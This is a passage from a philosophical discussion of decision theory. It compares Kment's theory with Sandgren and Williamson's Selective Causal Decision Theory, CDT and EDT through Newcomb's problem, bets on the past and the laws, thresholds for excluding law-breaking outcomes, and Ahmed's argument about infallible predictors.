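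Kment's theory can also produce abrupt changes in value. Teddy Seidenfeld first raised this objection, and Ahmed has raised it too. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem might be 99% confident in the forecast and think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. At first, it is certain that facts outside its influence make one of its options 99% likely without settling the choice. It then becomes certain that the likelihood is 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. At every one of these stages, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. But as soon as the agent becomes certain that the facts settle its choice, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000.

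Kment replies that each option's value depends on how likely the box is to be full, assuming that the facts allow that option. While the facts leave both options possible, this assumption is uninformative, and the credence that the box is full is 0.5. Once the facts settle the choice, assuming that they allow an option amounts to assuming that the agent takes it, and the credence becomes 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking two. Because these credences change suddenly, we should expect the values to change suddenly too.

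This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump itself incredible can still treat it as a reason not to evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts allow it. The objection is weaker when an agent gradually becomes more confident that something has settled its choice, because the weight *w* then rises gradually and the values change gradually with it.

### Comparison with Joyce

Joyce also makes the agent evaluate its options on an assumption, but for every option the assumption is that the deterministic law it believes in fails. Suppose the payoffs are those of Betting on the Past, but P is now a proposition about yesterday. If the law holds, P settles that the agent takes Bet 2, and "not P" settles that it takes Bet 1. If the law fails, the facts allow both bets. Suppose also that the agent has credence 0.98 in the law and thinks P has probability 0.5 whether or not the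 law holds.

| | Joyce | Kment |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 4.5 | −0.78 |
| Bet 2 | −4.5 | 0.78 |

Joyce's assumption removes whole columns, including the lawful results that the agent thinks are by far the most likely. Kment removes only what is incompatible with the option under evaluation, so the lawful loss from Bet 1 and the lawful gain from Bet 2 still count. His method also gives the sensible answer to the bet on determinism itself. If the agent's credence in determinism is 0.99 whichever bet the facts are assumed to allow, betting on it is worth 990,000, and betting against it to win $1 is worth −989,999.99.

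### Where the two procedures part

Kment's procedure and Williamson and Sandgren's Selective Causal Decision Theory give the same values in Betting on the Past and Uncertain of Determinism. Kment claims that his procedure has the advantage of covering bets on the past and bets on the laws with a single principle, whereas theirs needs a further repair for bets on the laws. He also describes a bet on the past that he thinks their procedure gets wrong.

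Yesterday someone tossed a biased coin, and the agent has credence 0.4 that it landed heads. The agent is certain of determinism, and its choice neither causally affects how the coin landed nor provides evidence about it. P is again the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that the agent takes the second bet. The first bet pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. The second pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails.

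If the agent takes the first bet, P is false, so it can win only if the coin landed heads. If it takes the second, P is true, so it wins if the coin landed tails. On Kment's theory, the first bet therefore has a value of 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent should take the second.

Kment says that Sandgren and Williamson would exclude nothing, because the laws allow the agent to win or lose with either bet. Their values would then match CDT's, which are 0.7 for the first bet and 0.3 for the second if the agent's credence in P is 0.5. But their published procedure excludes combinations of options and *states*, so we can also apply its three steps directly. The payoffs require only three dependency hypotheses. Brackets mark the combinations that the laws forbid.

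| | Heads | P and tails | Not P and tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 1 | (1) | 0 |
| Second bet | 0 | 1 | (0) |

Excluding those cells and scaling up the rest gives about 0.57 for the first bet and 0.43 for the second. These numbers differ from the ones Kment attributes to the theory, but his objection stands because the recommendation is the same and the first bet scores higher whatever the agent's credence in P.

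The "heads" column causes the trouble. It combines worlds where P is true, in which the laws rule out the first bet, with worlds where P is false, in which they allow it. Splitting the column would let the agent exclude the forbidden part, and the values would become 0.4 and 0.6, the same as Kment's. But the payoffs are the same in both halves, and Sandgren and Williamson don't allow states to be divided more finely than the payoffs require. They can't easily drop this rule, because it stops a determinist from splitting the columns of the ordinary Newcomb problem and ending up with one-boxing.

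Kment's columns include all the unaffected facts from the start, so his results don't depend on which of those facts affect the payoffs. In the Newcomb problem where a determinist receives an extra cent if the past and the laws settle one-boxing, the cent changes Selective Causal Decision Theory's recommendation, but Kment's theory recommends one-boxing with or without it.

The drawback is that an agent who is certain of determinism must follow EDT in every decision, including those that have nothing to do with laws or predictors. Neither side gives the following example. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for coffee and also causes an illness, while coffee itself is harmless. The agent values a cup of coffee at 1 and the illness at −100. Its credence that it has the gene is 0.6 if it drinks the coffee and 0.2 if it doesn't.

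Sandgren and Williamson's procedure excludes nothing here, because neither having the gene nor lacking it settles whether the agent drinks coffee. Drinking is better by 1, as it is under CDT, whether or not the agent believes in determinism. Under Kment's theory, a determinist should value drinking at 1 − 60 = −59 and abstaining at −20, and so should refuse a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a gene it already has or lacks. The problem disappears if the agent knows its own tastes well enough that its choice gives no further evidence about the gene, but agents don't always know their tastes that well.

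Kment's formula can recommend abstaining even if the agent is not a convinced determinist. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to drink or abstain, and that the correlation with the gene is the same whether or not its choice is predetermined, the formula recommends abstaining once the agent's credence that its choice is predetermined exceeds about 5%. The coin case is a good reason to doubt Sandgren and Williamson's rule about columns, but a causal decision theorist who adopted Kment's theory instead would have to give up causal reasoning in many of the everyday cases that made it attractive.

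## How sure the agent must be that an outcome breaks the laws

The first step in Selective Causal Decision Theory is to mark the outcomes that would break a law. In the cases so far, the agent was certain which outcomes those were, but people are rarely that certain about the laws of physics. Sandgren and Williamson describe a less confident agent in a case called Betting on the Past 3. The agent has credence 0.99 that P determines that it will take Bet 2, and credence 0.99 that "not P" determines that it will take Bet 1. The payoffs are Ahmed's. If P is true, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 wins $1. If P is false, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10.

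The agent might be less than certain because it is only 99% sure that some deterministic theory is true, or because it is certain of the laws but thinks they allow an occasional chance event that could interfere. Sandgren and Williamson treat both cases alike. They set aside a third, where the agent knows that P gives Bet 2 a *chance* of 0.99, because the laws in that case are indeterministic throughout.

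Sandgren and Williamson consider three standards for when an agent may exclude an outcome. The agent might need credence 1 that the outcome would break a law, credence above some threshold, or knowledge that it would break one. They don't choose among these, partly because they have no firm intuitions about what the agent should do.

Under the first standard, the agent excludes nothing, because 0.99 is less than 1. It calculates as CDT recommends, so Bet 1 is again better by 9, whatever the agent's credence in P. With a threshold below 0.99, such as 0.95, the agent excludes both the $10 prize and the $10 penalty, which makes Bet 1 worth −1 and Bet 2 worth 1. The knowledge standard gives one of these two results, depending on what the agent knows.

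Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives nearly the same values as the threshold without excluding any outcome. Suppose the probability is 0.99 that P is true if the agent takes Bet 2 and false if it takes Bet 1.

- Bet 1: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.89
- Bet 2: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

### Requiring certainty

The first standard may seem too strict, since an agent that takes Bet 1 is 99% sure to lose $1. Sandgren and Williamson are unsure how much this should count, but they offer a defence. In Ahmed's original case, the agent has no lawful way to win the $10. In Betting on the Past 3, it might win the $10 lawfully, though this is very unlikely. Causal decision theorists already take unlikely combinations into account, such as taking both boxes after the predictor has forecast one-boxing. They also ignore bad news that an option gives about things the agent can't influence. On this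 view, a tiny drop from certainty can matter because it can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. Critics deny that such a small drop in confidence in a predictor could matter.

However, a real agent may never meet a standard that requires certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* describes an approach that measures people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. On this approach, someone who is certain of a proposition would accept any bet on it that could bring a gain, whatever they stood to lose. Some philosophers think a person could reasonably refuse to bet on "all bachelors are unmarried" if losing meant that their family would be tortured to death. If people aren't certain even of that, they aren't certain of any law of physics. Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, don't see this as a problem, because they want a theory for agents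 who are uncertain about nearly everything.

If they are right, a real agent that follows the strict standard never excludes any outcome, so Selective Causal Decision Theory always recommends the same act as CDT. Even an agent with credence 0.999999 that the $10 prize is unlawful should then take Bet 1. A defender can say that Ahmed stipulated certainty, so the theory still answers his case as he stated it. But anyone who finds Bet 1 foolish for a certain agent will probably find it foolish for a nearly certain one too.

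A strong feeling of certainty isn't enough to exclude an outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, someone can be certain that it is raining in Paris without any reason to think so. A crank can be just as certain of a theory of physics. Sandgren and Williamson therefore say that the clearest cases for exclusion are those where the agent is *rationally* certain.

### Credence 0 and impossibility

An agent that is certain an outcome would break a law has credence 0 that it could happen lawfully. But an outcome can have credence 0 and still be possible. A fair coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads on its first two tosses and a 1/2ⁿ chance of landing heads on its first *n*. If someone tosses the coin forever, the chance that it always lands heads is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every *n*, so it must be 0. Yet it could happen, since the coin can land heads on each toss whatever it did on the others. Each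 infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability 0 for the same reason, and one of them has to occur.

In *Rationality*, a chapter of *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story*, Weatherson (2024) uses such coins to show that a possibility with probability 0 can still affect a choice. The argument comes from Timothy Williamson, who is not Sandgren's co-author. One bet wins if an endlessly tossed coin lands heads at least once, and a second wins if it lands heads at least once *after the first toss*. Both have probability 1 of winning. But the first bet wins whenever the second does, and it also wins if the coin lands heads on the first toss and tails forever after. If the two bets pay the same, it makes sense to choose the first.

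For people who take such cases seriously, Sandgren and Williamson suggest an even stricter test. The agent may exclude an outcome only if its lawful occurrence is *doxastically impossible*, meaning that the agent's beliefs rule out every possibility, however improbable, in which the outcome occurs and the actual laws hold.

The stricter test can have odd results. Suppose the agent believes that the past settles its choice unless a coin, tossed infinitely many times at ever greater speed, landed heads every time yesterday. If the coin did land heads every time, the laws leave both bets open. The agent has credence 1 that winning the $10 would break a law, so the ordinary strict standard excludes the prize and favours Bet 2. The stricter test keeps both $10 outcomes and favours Bet 1 by 9. It may be reasonable to let a possibility with credence 0 break a tie between two coin bets, but here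 it makes the agent choose a bet that it has credence 1 of losing. Still, the stricter test fits Sandgren and Williamson's defence of the strict standard better than the standard itself does, because their defence relied on the difference between impossible and possible outcomes, and credence 1 doesn't match that difference exactly.

### Setting a threshold

The threshold standard applies to real agents, but what they should do under it changes abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, an agent with a credence of 0.99 should take Bet 2, which is better by 2, while an agent with a credence of 0.9899 should take Bet 1, which is better by 9. It is hard to believe that so small a difference in credence matters this much, or that there is a good reason to put the threshold at 0.99.

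Sandgren and Williamson reply that many ordinary concepts raise the same difficulty. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Some philosophers conclude that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, and others that the boundary is vague. Trying to win the $10 is clearly futile in the original Betting on the Past, and no outcome is futile in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Cases in between may have no definite answer. For example, if an agent is 98% confident that winning $1,001,000 by two-boxing would require a violation of the laws, it may be indeterminate whether the agent ought to take both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson find this plausible because it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a person is free to bring something about.

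Weatherson rejects a similar reply in a debate about belief. Some philosophers think that believing something just means having a credence in it above a vague threshold. Weatherson objects that, on theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, there is still a threshold somewhere. He also compares the threshold to the line between hot days and other days. Electricity use may be higher on hot days, but any precise law about it will refer to the temperature, not to whether the day counts as hot. Weatherson thinks belief is more important to explaining behaviour than this comparison allows. If futility *is* like heat, though, the basic rule for choosing should refer to the agent's credence, and a threshold would be at best a rough summary of that rule.

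Another problem with a fixed threshold is that it doesn't vary with the size of the payoffs. Suppose Bet 1 pays $10 million instead of $10 if P is true. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent still excludes the prize and takes Bet 2. It gains $2 but gives up a small chance of winning $10 million in a way the laws allow. Weatherson (2024) makes the same point about everyday risks in *Knowledge*, another chapter of the book. People planning a sunny day out can reasonably ignore a 1 in 500 chance of a shower, but a house's yearly chance of fire, also about 1 in 500, is no reason to go without fire insurance.

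Small doubts can also add up. If the agent's two beliefs in Betting on the Past 3 are independent, its credence that both are true is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. With a threshold of 0.985, it would exclude both outcomes even though its credence that both exclusions are correct is below the threshold. With 100 such outcomes, its credence that all the exclusions are correct would be about 0.37.

The agent can avoid all these problems by representing its uncertainty in the columns of its decision table. Suppose it splits each state in two, according to whether the laws determine its choice, and its credence in P is 0.5 in either case. Brackets mark the outcomes that are certain to break a law.

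| | P, settled (0.495) | P, not settled (0.005) | Not P, settled (0.495) | Not P, not settled (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | (10) | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | 1 | (−10) | −10 |

If the agent excludes only the bracketed outcomes and scales up the other credences, Bet 1 is worth about −0.89 and Bet 2 about 0.89. Bet 2 is better when the agent's credence that the laws settle its choice is above 0.9. The payoffs determine this boundary, so it isn't arbitrary, and the bets' values don't jump there because both are 0. If the prize is $10 million, Bet 1 is worth about $99,000, and the boundary rises to about 0.9999998.

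The theory that evaluates each option on the assumption that the facts allow it gives the same values. Sandgren and Williamson's theory doesn't allow this table, because the table divides the states more finely than the payoffs require. But their theory would require this division if the agent also received one cent whenever the laws settled its choice. Even the strict standard would then favour Bet 2, so the one-cent bonus would change its recommendation in Betting on the Past 3.

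### Requiring knowledge

Under the third standard, both the agent's confidence in its belief about the laws and how it formed that belief matter. Sandgren and Williamson mention variants that require only belief, only justified belief, or knowledge of a particular quality. They take the main idea from Weatherson's *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* (2012). As they read Weatherson, people know something if and only if they can legitimately write it into their decision table.

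Weatherson's 2024 book defends one half of this claim. Under his principle Knowledge Allows Exclusion, someone who knows that a possibility doesn't obtain may use a table that leaves it out. He stays neutral on whether they may leave out *only* possibilities they know don't obtain.

His main argument for the principle concerds two ice cream trucks on a beach with five locations in a row. Two customers stand at each location and buy from the nearest truck, or one from each if the trucks are equally near. Each driver wants to sell as much as possible. Wherever the other truck goes, a truck sells more at location 2 than at location 1, and more at location 4 than at location 5. If each driver knows that the other is rational, both know that neither truck will park at an end of the beach. Location 3 is then best whatever the other driver does, so both trucks go there.

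The drivers can take this last step only if they ignore the ends. If the other truck were at location 1, a driver would sell 8 ice creams at location 2 and only 7 at location 3. Weatherson thinks that the drivers reason well, and that they are entitled to ignore the ends simply because they know the other truck won't be there.

Weatherson argues that people often can't avoid excluding outcomes by adding a "none of the above" column to every table, because they wouldn't know what values to put in it. Someone planning a Super Bowl party can list the 32 teams that might win, but can't sensibly put a single value on "none of the above". If none of the 32 wins, the league may have cancelled the game, which would be terrible for the party, or added an exciting new team, which would be wonderful.

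Weatherson's principle concerns whole states, while Sandgren and Williamson want to exclude a combination of an option and a state. They consider this a natural extension, but it needs a limit. An agent that trusts an excellent predictor might know that it won't take both boxes and find the million. If this knowledge were enough to exclude the outcome, the agent would have to take one box. Sandgren and Williamson therefore require the agent to know that the outcome would break a law, not just that it won't happen.

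### Knowledge that depends on the bet

Weatherson (2024) also thinks that what people know depends on their interests. The example in *Interests* is Anisa, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She then plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. The red sentence says that two plus two equals four, and the blue one says that the battle took place in 1415. Picking blue would be a needless risk. But if Anisa knew the date, she could ignore the possibility that the book is wrong, and picking blue would be as good as picking red. Weatherson concludes that she knew the date before the game but doesn't know it while playing. The same reasoning would apply if the blue sentence stated a well-confirmed law of physics.

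Other philosophers with similar views say that knowledge disappears when the stakes are high. Friedman (2026), in a symposium on Weatherson's book, describes the kind of example they use. On a busy Friday, Lois decides to deposit a cheque the next day, because she remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. If she is wrong, she can easily go on Monday, and most people would say she knows that the bank will be open. The question is whether someone with the same evidence would know this if being wrong would be a disaster.

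Weatherson thinks that long odds matter and high stakes don't. Suppose that, compared with a safe option, a risky one gains *G* if a proposition *h* is true and loses *L* if it is false. The risk is worth taking only if

*Pr*(*h*) / (1 − *Pr*(*h*)) > *L* / *G*

If this condition fails, Weatherson says, the person doesn't know *h*. In one of his examples, Darja remembers the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination from a book. She can win $50 by giving the date, and she may look it up first at almost no cost. If looking it up costs one cent, answering from memory instead leaves her $0.01 better off if she is right and $49.99 worse off if she is wrong, so she should do it only if she is more than 99.98% confident. She therefore probably doesn't know the date, although only $50 is at stake.

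This makes the knowledge standard more flexible than a fixed threshold. An agent might know that the laws rule out a $10 prize, but lose that knowledge if the prize rises to $10 million. However, the agent's knowledge can also depend on what it is thinking about. Weatherson says that people who are considering the exact probability of a proposition, and think it is less than 1, are not in a position to know the proposition. So an agent that asks itself how probable it is that P determines Bet 2, and answers 0.99, doesn't know that it does. Another agent with the same evidence may know this because it never considered the probability. The knowledge standard could then recommend Bet 1 to the first agent and Bet 2 to the second.

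Weatherson (2024) writes in *Preface* that he used to think people lose knowledge when relying on it would lead them to the wrong answer. He now thinks they lose it when it would be a bad starting point for their inquiry because it might be false, even if they would reach the right answer anyway. He still thinks people know something only if the rational answers to the questions they are interested in are the same whether or not they take it as given.

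That condition causes trouble for Sandgren and Williamson's procedure. If the agent in Betting on the Past 3 takes it as given that both $10 outcomes would break a law, it excludes them and Bet 2 is better. If it doesn't, it excludes nothing and Bet 1 is better. Since the better bet depends on this assumption, the agent doesn't know that the outcomes would break a law, and so it can't exclude them. More generally, whenever excluding outcomes would change the choice of an agent that is less than certain they would break a law, the agent lacks the knowledge it needs to exclude them. The knowledge standard therefore leads to the same choices as the strict one.

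Sandgren and Williamson could reply that counting every outcome in full is the wrong way to choose when the agent doesn't take the laws as given. With the divided columns, for example, Bet 2 is better either way, so the agent may know that the outcomes would break a law. But the divided table already recommends Bet 2, so the knowledge standard adds nothing.

They could instead adopt a theory on which knowledge doesn't depend on the agent's interests. Weatherson believes that most philosophers who write about such cases hold this view. If an agent keeps its knowledge whatever bets it faces, and knowing that an outcome would break a law is enough to exclude it, the agent may ignore such an outcome whether it pays $10 or $10 million. Most of these philosophers avoid such conclusions by denying that it is always rational to act on what you know. But if they are right, an agent can know that an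 outcome would break a law and still have to take it into account.

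## Why certainty about the laws differs from trust in a predictor

An agent can be certain that an outcome won't happen without knowing of any law against it. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible, the agent is certain that it won't take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find nothing. An encyclopaedia entry, *Newcomb's problem*, marks both outcomes "Impossible" in its table.

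| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | impossible |
| Takes both boxes | impossible | 1,000 |

This table looks just like the one for a Newcomb problem in which known laws guarantee the forecast. In that problem, excluding the impossible cells favours one-boxing. Anyone who thinks only a law can justify excluding those cells has to explain why complete trust in a predictor isn't enough.

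Newcomb would have taken one box. Benford (2010), a co-author of his, recalls that his reason was "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick favoured taking both boxes when the forecast is almost certainly right, but found it natural to reason differently when the agent knows that it is right. The agent then knows that taking both boxes will yield $1,000 and taking one will yield $1 million. He also asked whether two-boxers really want to say that a minute chance of error makes the difference, so that they would take one box if the predictor was never wrong but both if it was wrong once in 20 billion cases.

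### The continuity objection

Seidenfeld turned this worry into an objection in 1984. Sandgren and Williamson describe it as applying to any theory that recommends one option when the agent is certain the predictor is correct and another when the agent's credence is slightly below 1. Seidenfeld thinks such a small drop in credence can't change what the agent ought to do.

Neither EDT nor CDT has this problem. For a predictor with accuracy *q*, EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so one-boxing is ahead by 979,000 at 99% accuracy and by 999,000 at 100%. Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 at any accuracy, including 100%. The problem arises for someone who agrees with CDT below 100% accuracy and with EDT at 100%, because the advantage of one-boxing then jumps from −1,000 to 999,000.

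An option's value is a weighted average of payoffs between $0 and $1,001,000, so moving one billionth of the weight from one cell to another changes that value by at most about a tenth of a cent. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of error therefore can't explain the million-dollar jump. The agent must have started to weight the outcomes differently, and it needs a reason for doing so.

Sobel holds that an agent facing an infallible predictor has no decision to make. On this view, the advice doesn't reverse when the agent becomes certain, because there is no longer any advice to give. But the change is still sudden, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of a false prediction means that the agent has a decision and should take both boxes.

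Sandgren and Williamson say the objection doesn't directly apply to their theory, because they exclude outcomes that break a law, not outcomes that would prove a predictor wrong. If the agent is certain of the forecast but knows of no law that guarantees it, all four cells stay in the table. The agent should take both boxes, just as it should if the predictor is 99% accurate. But their theory has a similar problem when an agent's confidence about the laws falls just below certainty, so they must choose between strict and more lenient standards for exclusion.

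### Ahmed's lottery

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. He calls a predictor "infallible" if it is certain to be correct in the actual world, even if it could have been wrong.

According to Sandgren and Williamson, his argument redescribes an ordinary predictor as a lottery in which one of 100 tickets has been drawn. Ninety-nine tickets stand for a predictor that is certainly correct, and one for a predictor that is certainly incorrect. The agent doesn't know which ticket was drawn, so it has credence 0.99 that the forecast is right, as in the ordinary problem.

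| | Certainly correct (0.99) | Certainly incorrect (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

An agent that would take one box when certain that the predictor is correct must think that one-boxing is better by 999,000 in the left-hand column, where the predictor is correct. In the right-hand column, where the predictor is wrong, two-boxing is better by 1,001,000. Weighting the columns by the agent's credences gives the options the same values as under EDT, so one-boxing is better at any accuracy above 50.05%. Anyone who takes one box when the predictor is infallible therefore seems committed to taking one box in nearly every Newcomb problem.

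Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, discuss the same columns for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. One-boxing seems obvious when the table is drawn this way, but if the columns are the predictor's forecasts, two-boxing is better in each. Schmidtz and Wright think the "correct" and "mistaken" columns can mislead because they make a correlation look like something the agent can exploit. The question is whether the choice influences what is in the box, and the table doesn't show this.

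### The certainty effect

Ahmed's paper cites *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which reports experiments on how people respond to certainty. Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. For one set of three problems, they gave each problem to a different group. They told the students that one participant in ten, already picked at random, would play for real money. To settle the gambles, they drew a ball from a bag in front of the students, and they paid the winners immediately.

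| Group | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| 81 students | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| 85 students, two-stage game | $30 for certain in the second stage | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage | 74% |

The chances faced by the 81 students are a quarter of those faced by the 77. This shouldn't affect the choice of someone who maximises expected utility, because anyone who prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Yet most of the 77 preferred the safer option, and most of the 81 preferred the riskier one. Cutting an outcome's probability by a given factor matters more to people if the outcome was certain to begin with. Tversky and Kahneman call this the certainty effect, which the economist Maurice Allais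 had discovered earlier.

The two-stage game had a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with no prize. The students had to choose before it began, so they were choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. But they chose much as if the $30 were certain. Tversky and Kahneman call this a pseudocertainty effect, and suggest that people evaluated the options as if they had already reached the second stage. They also cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowers the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when they read that it worked in half of all cases.

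If the same effect shapes intuitions about Newcomb's problem, we can learn little about rational choice from the feeling that an infallible predictor is special. But the experiments don't quite match the case. The students chose between options close in value, $30 for certain and an average of $36, so a modest distortion could change which one they preferred. With a 99% forecast, the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing are far apart. Overvaluing certainty might make one-boxing seem a little less attractive than it should at 99%, but that alone wouldn't make two-boxing look better.

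The dominance argument persuades people to take both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate. If they stop following it at 100%, perhaps the prospect of a guaranteed million has distracted them. In that case, one-boxing with an infallible predictor would be the mistake, and a causal decision theorist who always takes both boxes would be consistent. Evidence of such an illusion can suggest that the choice should be the same in both cases, but it doesn't settle which choice is right.

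The lottery may also mislead people by presenting a fallible predictor as a chance of facing an infallible one. They may then give too much weight to what would be certain if the predictor were infallible. The two-stage game is only loosely similar, because the students won nothing if the first stage went badly, whatever they had chosen, whereas the choice in the lottery matters even if the predictor is incorrect.

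A perfect record could also change people's minds for a better reason. Someone who hears that a predictor has never been wrong might well begin to suspect that their choice has some hidden influence on the prediction, even if the story says that it has none. Schmidtz and Wright say that someone who can't rule out such influence has reason to take only the opaque box. Ordinary causal reasoning supports this. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's payoffs has credence *r* that its choice controls whether the million is there, and otherwise believes that the choice makes no difference. One-boxing is then better by 999,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*), which is positive if *r* is above 1 in 1,000.

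### Why "correct" isn't a state

Sandgren and Williamson respond to the lottery argument by arguing that "certainly correct" and "certainly incorrect" are not dependency hypotheses. We can see why by listing the four possible combinations of forecast and choice.

| Forecast | Agent takes | Forecast is | One box would pay | Both boxes would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Correct | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
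| One box | Both | Incorrect | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Both | One box | Incorrect | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both | Both | Correct | 0 | 1,000 |

A dependency hypothesis must settle what each option would yield, and the forecast does this because it fixes what is in the opaque box. Knowing only that the forecast is correct leaves open whether taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000 or $1,000. The agent also has some influence over whether the forecast is correct. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, the agent makes the forecast correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking both. The columns in the lottery table therefore have the same fault as the exam student's "passes" and "fails".

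This answers the argument as long as "certainly correct" describes only how the forecast turns out. A critic could make the lottery more concrete by supposing that a ball drawn yesterday decided which of two machines would make the forecast, and that known laws guarantee one machine is always right and the other always wrong. The agent can't influence which machine made the forecast. If the columns specify both the machine and the forecast, the laws rule out one option in every column. Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 that the accurate machine made the forecast and, given either machine, considers both choices equally likely. Once the forbidden outcomes are excluded, the expected payoff is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

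Sandgren and Williamson can still reject these columns, because the payoffs depend on the contents of the box and not on the machine. But their defence now rests entirely on the rule against dividing states more finely than the payoffs require. That rule caused trouble in the biased-coin bet, and it would no longer exclude the columns if even a one-cent bonus depended on the machine. Ahmed's argument, which is weak when the predictor merely happens to be right, is therefore much stronger when the predictor's accuracy follows from known laws.

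### What could make a predictor infallible

An agent that is certain a forecast is correct must have some reason for its certainty. If the reason is that the laws and the past settle both the forecast and the choice, taking both boxes and finding the million would break a law. If the reason is that the forecast depends on the choice, as it might if the predictor could see the future, then the agent influences what is in the box, and CDT itself recommends one-boxing. If neither is true, only luck could make the forecast correct, and it is hard to see how an agent could reasonably be certain that it is correct.

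This may explain why one-boxing seems more reasonable when the predictor is infallible. People who hear that the predictor can't be wrong probably imagine one of the first two kinds of mechanism, and both give them a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on the evidence their choice provides. Going from near certainty to certainty would then matter because it changes what people believe about the mechanism.

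A law can restrict an agent's options in a way that a correct forecast can't. This may be because the forecast's correctness depends partly on what the agent does, while the laws don't. An agent that holds the laws fixed while it considers each option is holding fixed something it can't influence. If it held the forecast's correctness fixed, it would be treating a result of its choice as though it were already there before the choice.

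An evidential decision theorist will reply, correctly, that this difference doesn't help the two-boxer, who is certain to leave with $1,000 in either case. A causal decision theorist has to accept this, but can still use the difference to exclude law-breaking outcomes without having to exclude everything the agent is certain won't happen.

### Kment's three Newcomb problems

Kment also thinks an agent's confidence in the predictor is the wrong thing to focus on. His theory relies instead on the agent's credence that unaffected facts settle whether it takes one box or both, and he divides Newcomb problems into three types on that basis.

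An agent should take one box if it is certain that such facts settle its choice, and both if it is certain that they don't. In either case, its confidence in the forecast makes no difference. If the agent is unsure whether they settle its choice, either option could be right. The four theories give the following advice in some cases where the agent is certain one way or the other.

| What the agent believes | CDT | Sandgren and Williamson | Kment | EDT |
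|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is certainly correct because known laws guarantee it | Both | One | One | One |
| The forecast is certainly correct, but nothing settles the choice | Both | Both | Both | One |
| The forecast is 99% likely to be correct, and unknown facts settle the choice | Both | Both | One | One |
| The forecast is 99% likely to be correct, and nothing settles the choice | Both | Both | Both | One |

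Neither revised theory changes its advice simply because the forecast becomes certain. They disagree when the agent believes that something has settled its choice but doesn't know of a law that rules out either outcome. In that case, Sandgren and Williamson's agent has no outcome to exclude, while Kment's agent reasons as EDT recommends.

Few people are certain whether their choices are predetermined, so for most of us Kment's theory averages the evidential and causal values. The following example uses his formula but isn't his. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that it will take one box and 0.5 that it will take both, and is 99% confident in the forecast. It has credence *d* that unaffected facts settle its choice, and it thinks this is independent both of which choice it will make and of whether the forecast is correct.

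To evaluate one-boxing, the agent assumes that the facts allow it. They do so if nothing settles the choice, which has credence 1 − *d*, or if they settle one-boxing, which has credence *d*/2. Given that assumption, the credence that they settle the choice is

*w* = (*d*/2) / (1 − *d*/2) = *d* / (2 − *d*)

By the same reasoning, *w* has the same value for two-boxing. If the facts settle the choice, one-boxing is better by 979,000. If they don't, two-boxing is better by 1,000. The agent should therefore take one box if

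979,000*w* > 1,000(1 − *w*)

Therefore *w* must exceed 1/980, and so *d* must exceed 2/981, or about 0.2%. If the agent also thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty when nothing settles its choice, the values are as follows.

| Credence that the choice is settled | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,245 | 500,755 |
| 1% | 502,462 | 498,538 |
| 50% | 663,333 | 337,667 |
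| 100% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The threshold is low partly because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the opaque box might hold $10,000 instead of a million, the agent should take both boxes until its credence that its choice is settled reaches about 18.5%. With the original million, the threshold is still only about 1% even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. But if the agent is certain that nothing settles its choice, it should take both boxes even with a perfect predictor.

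This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants Kment's theory to preserve two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems. The theory recommends two-boxing in such a case only if the agent is more than 99.8% confident that nothing has already settled its choice. Determinism is an open question, so few agents could reasonably be that confident. A good predictor might also lower their confidence, since the obvious way to predict choices is to find facts that settle them.

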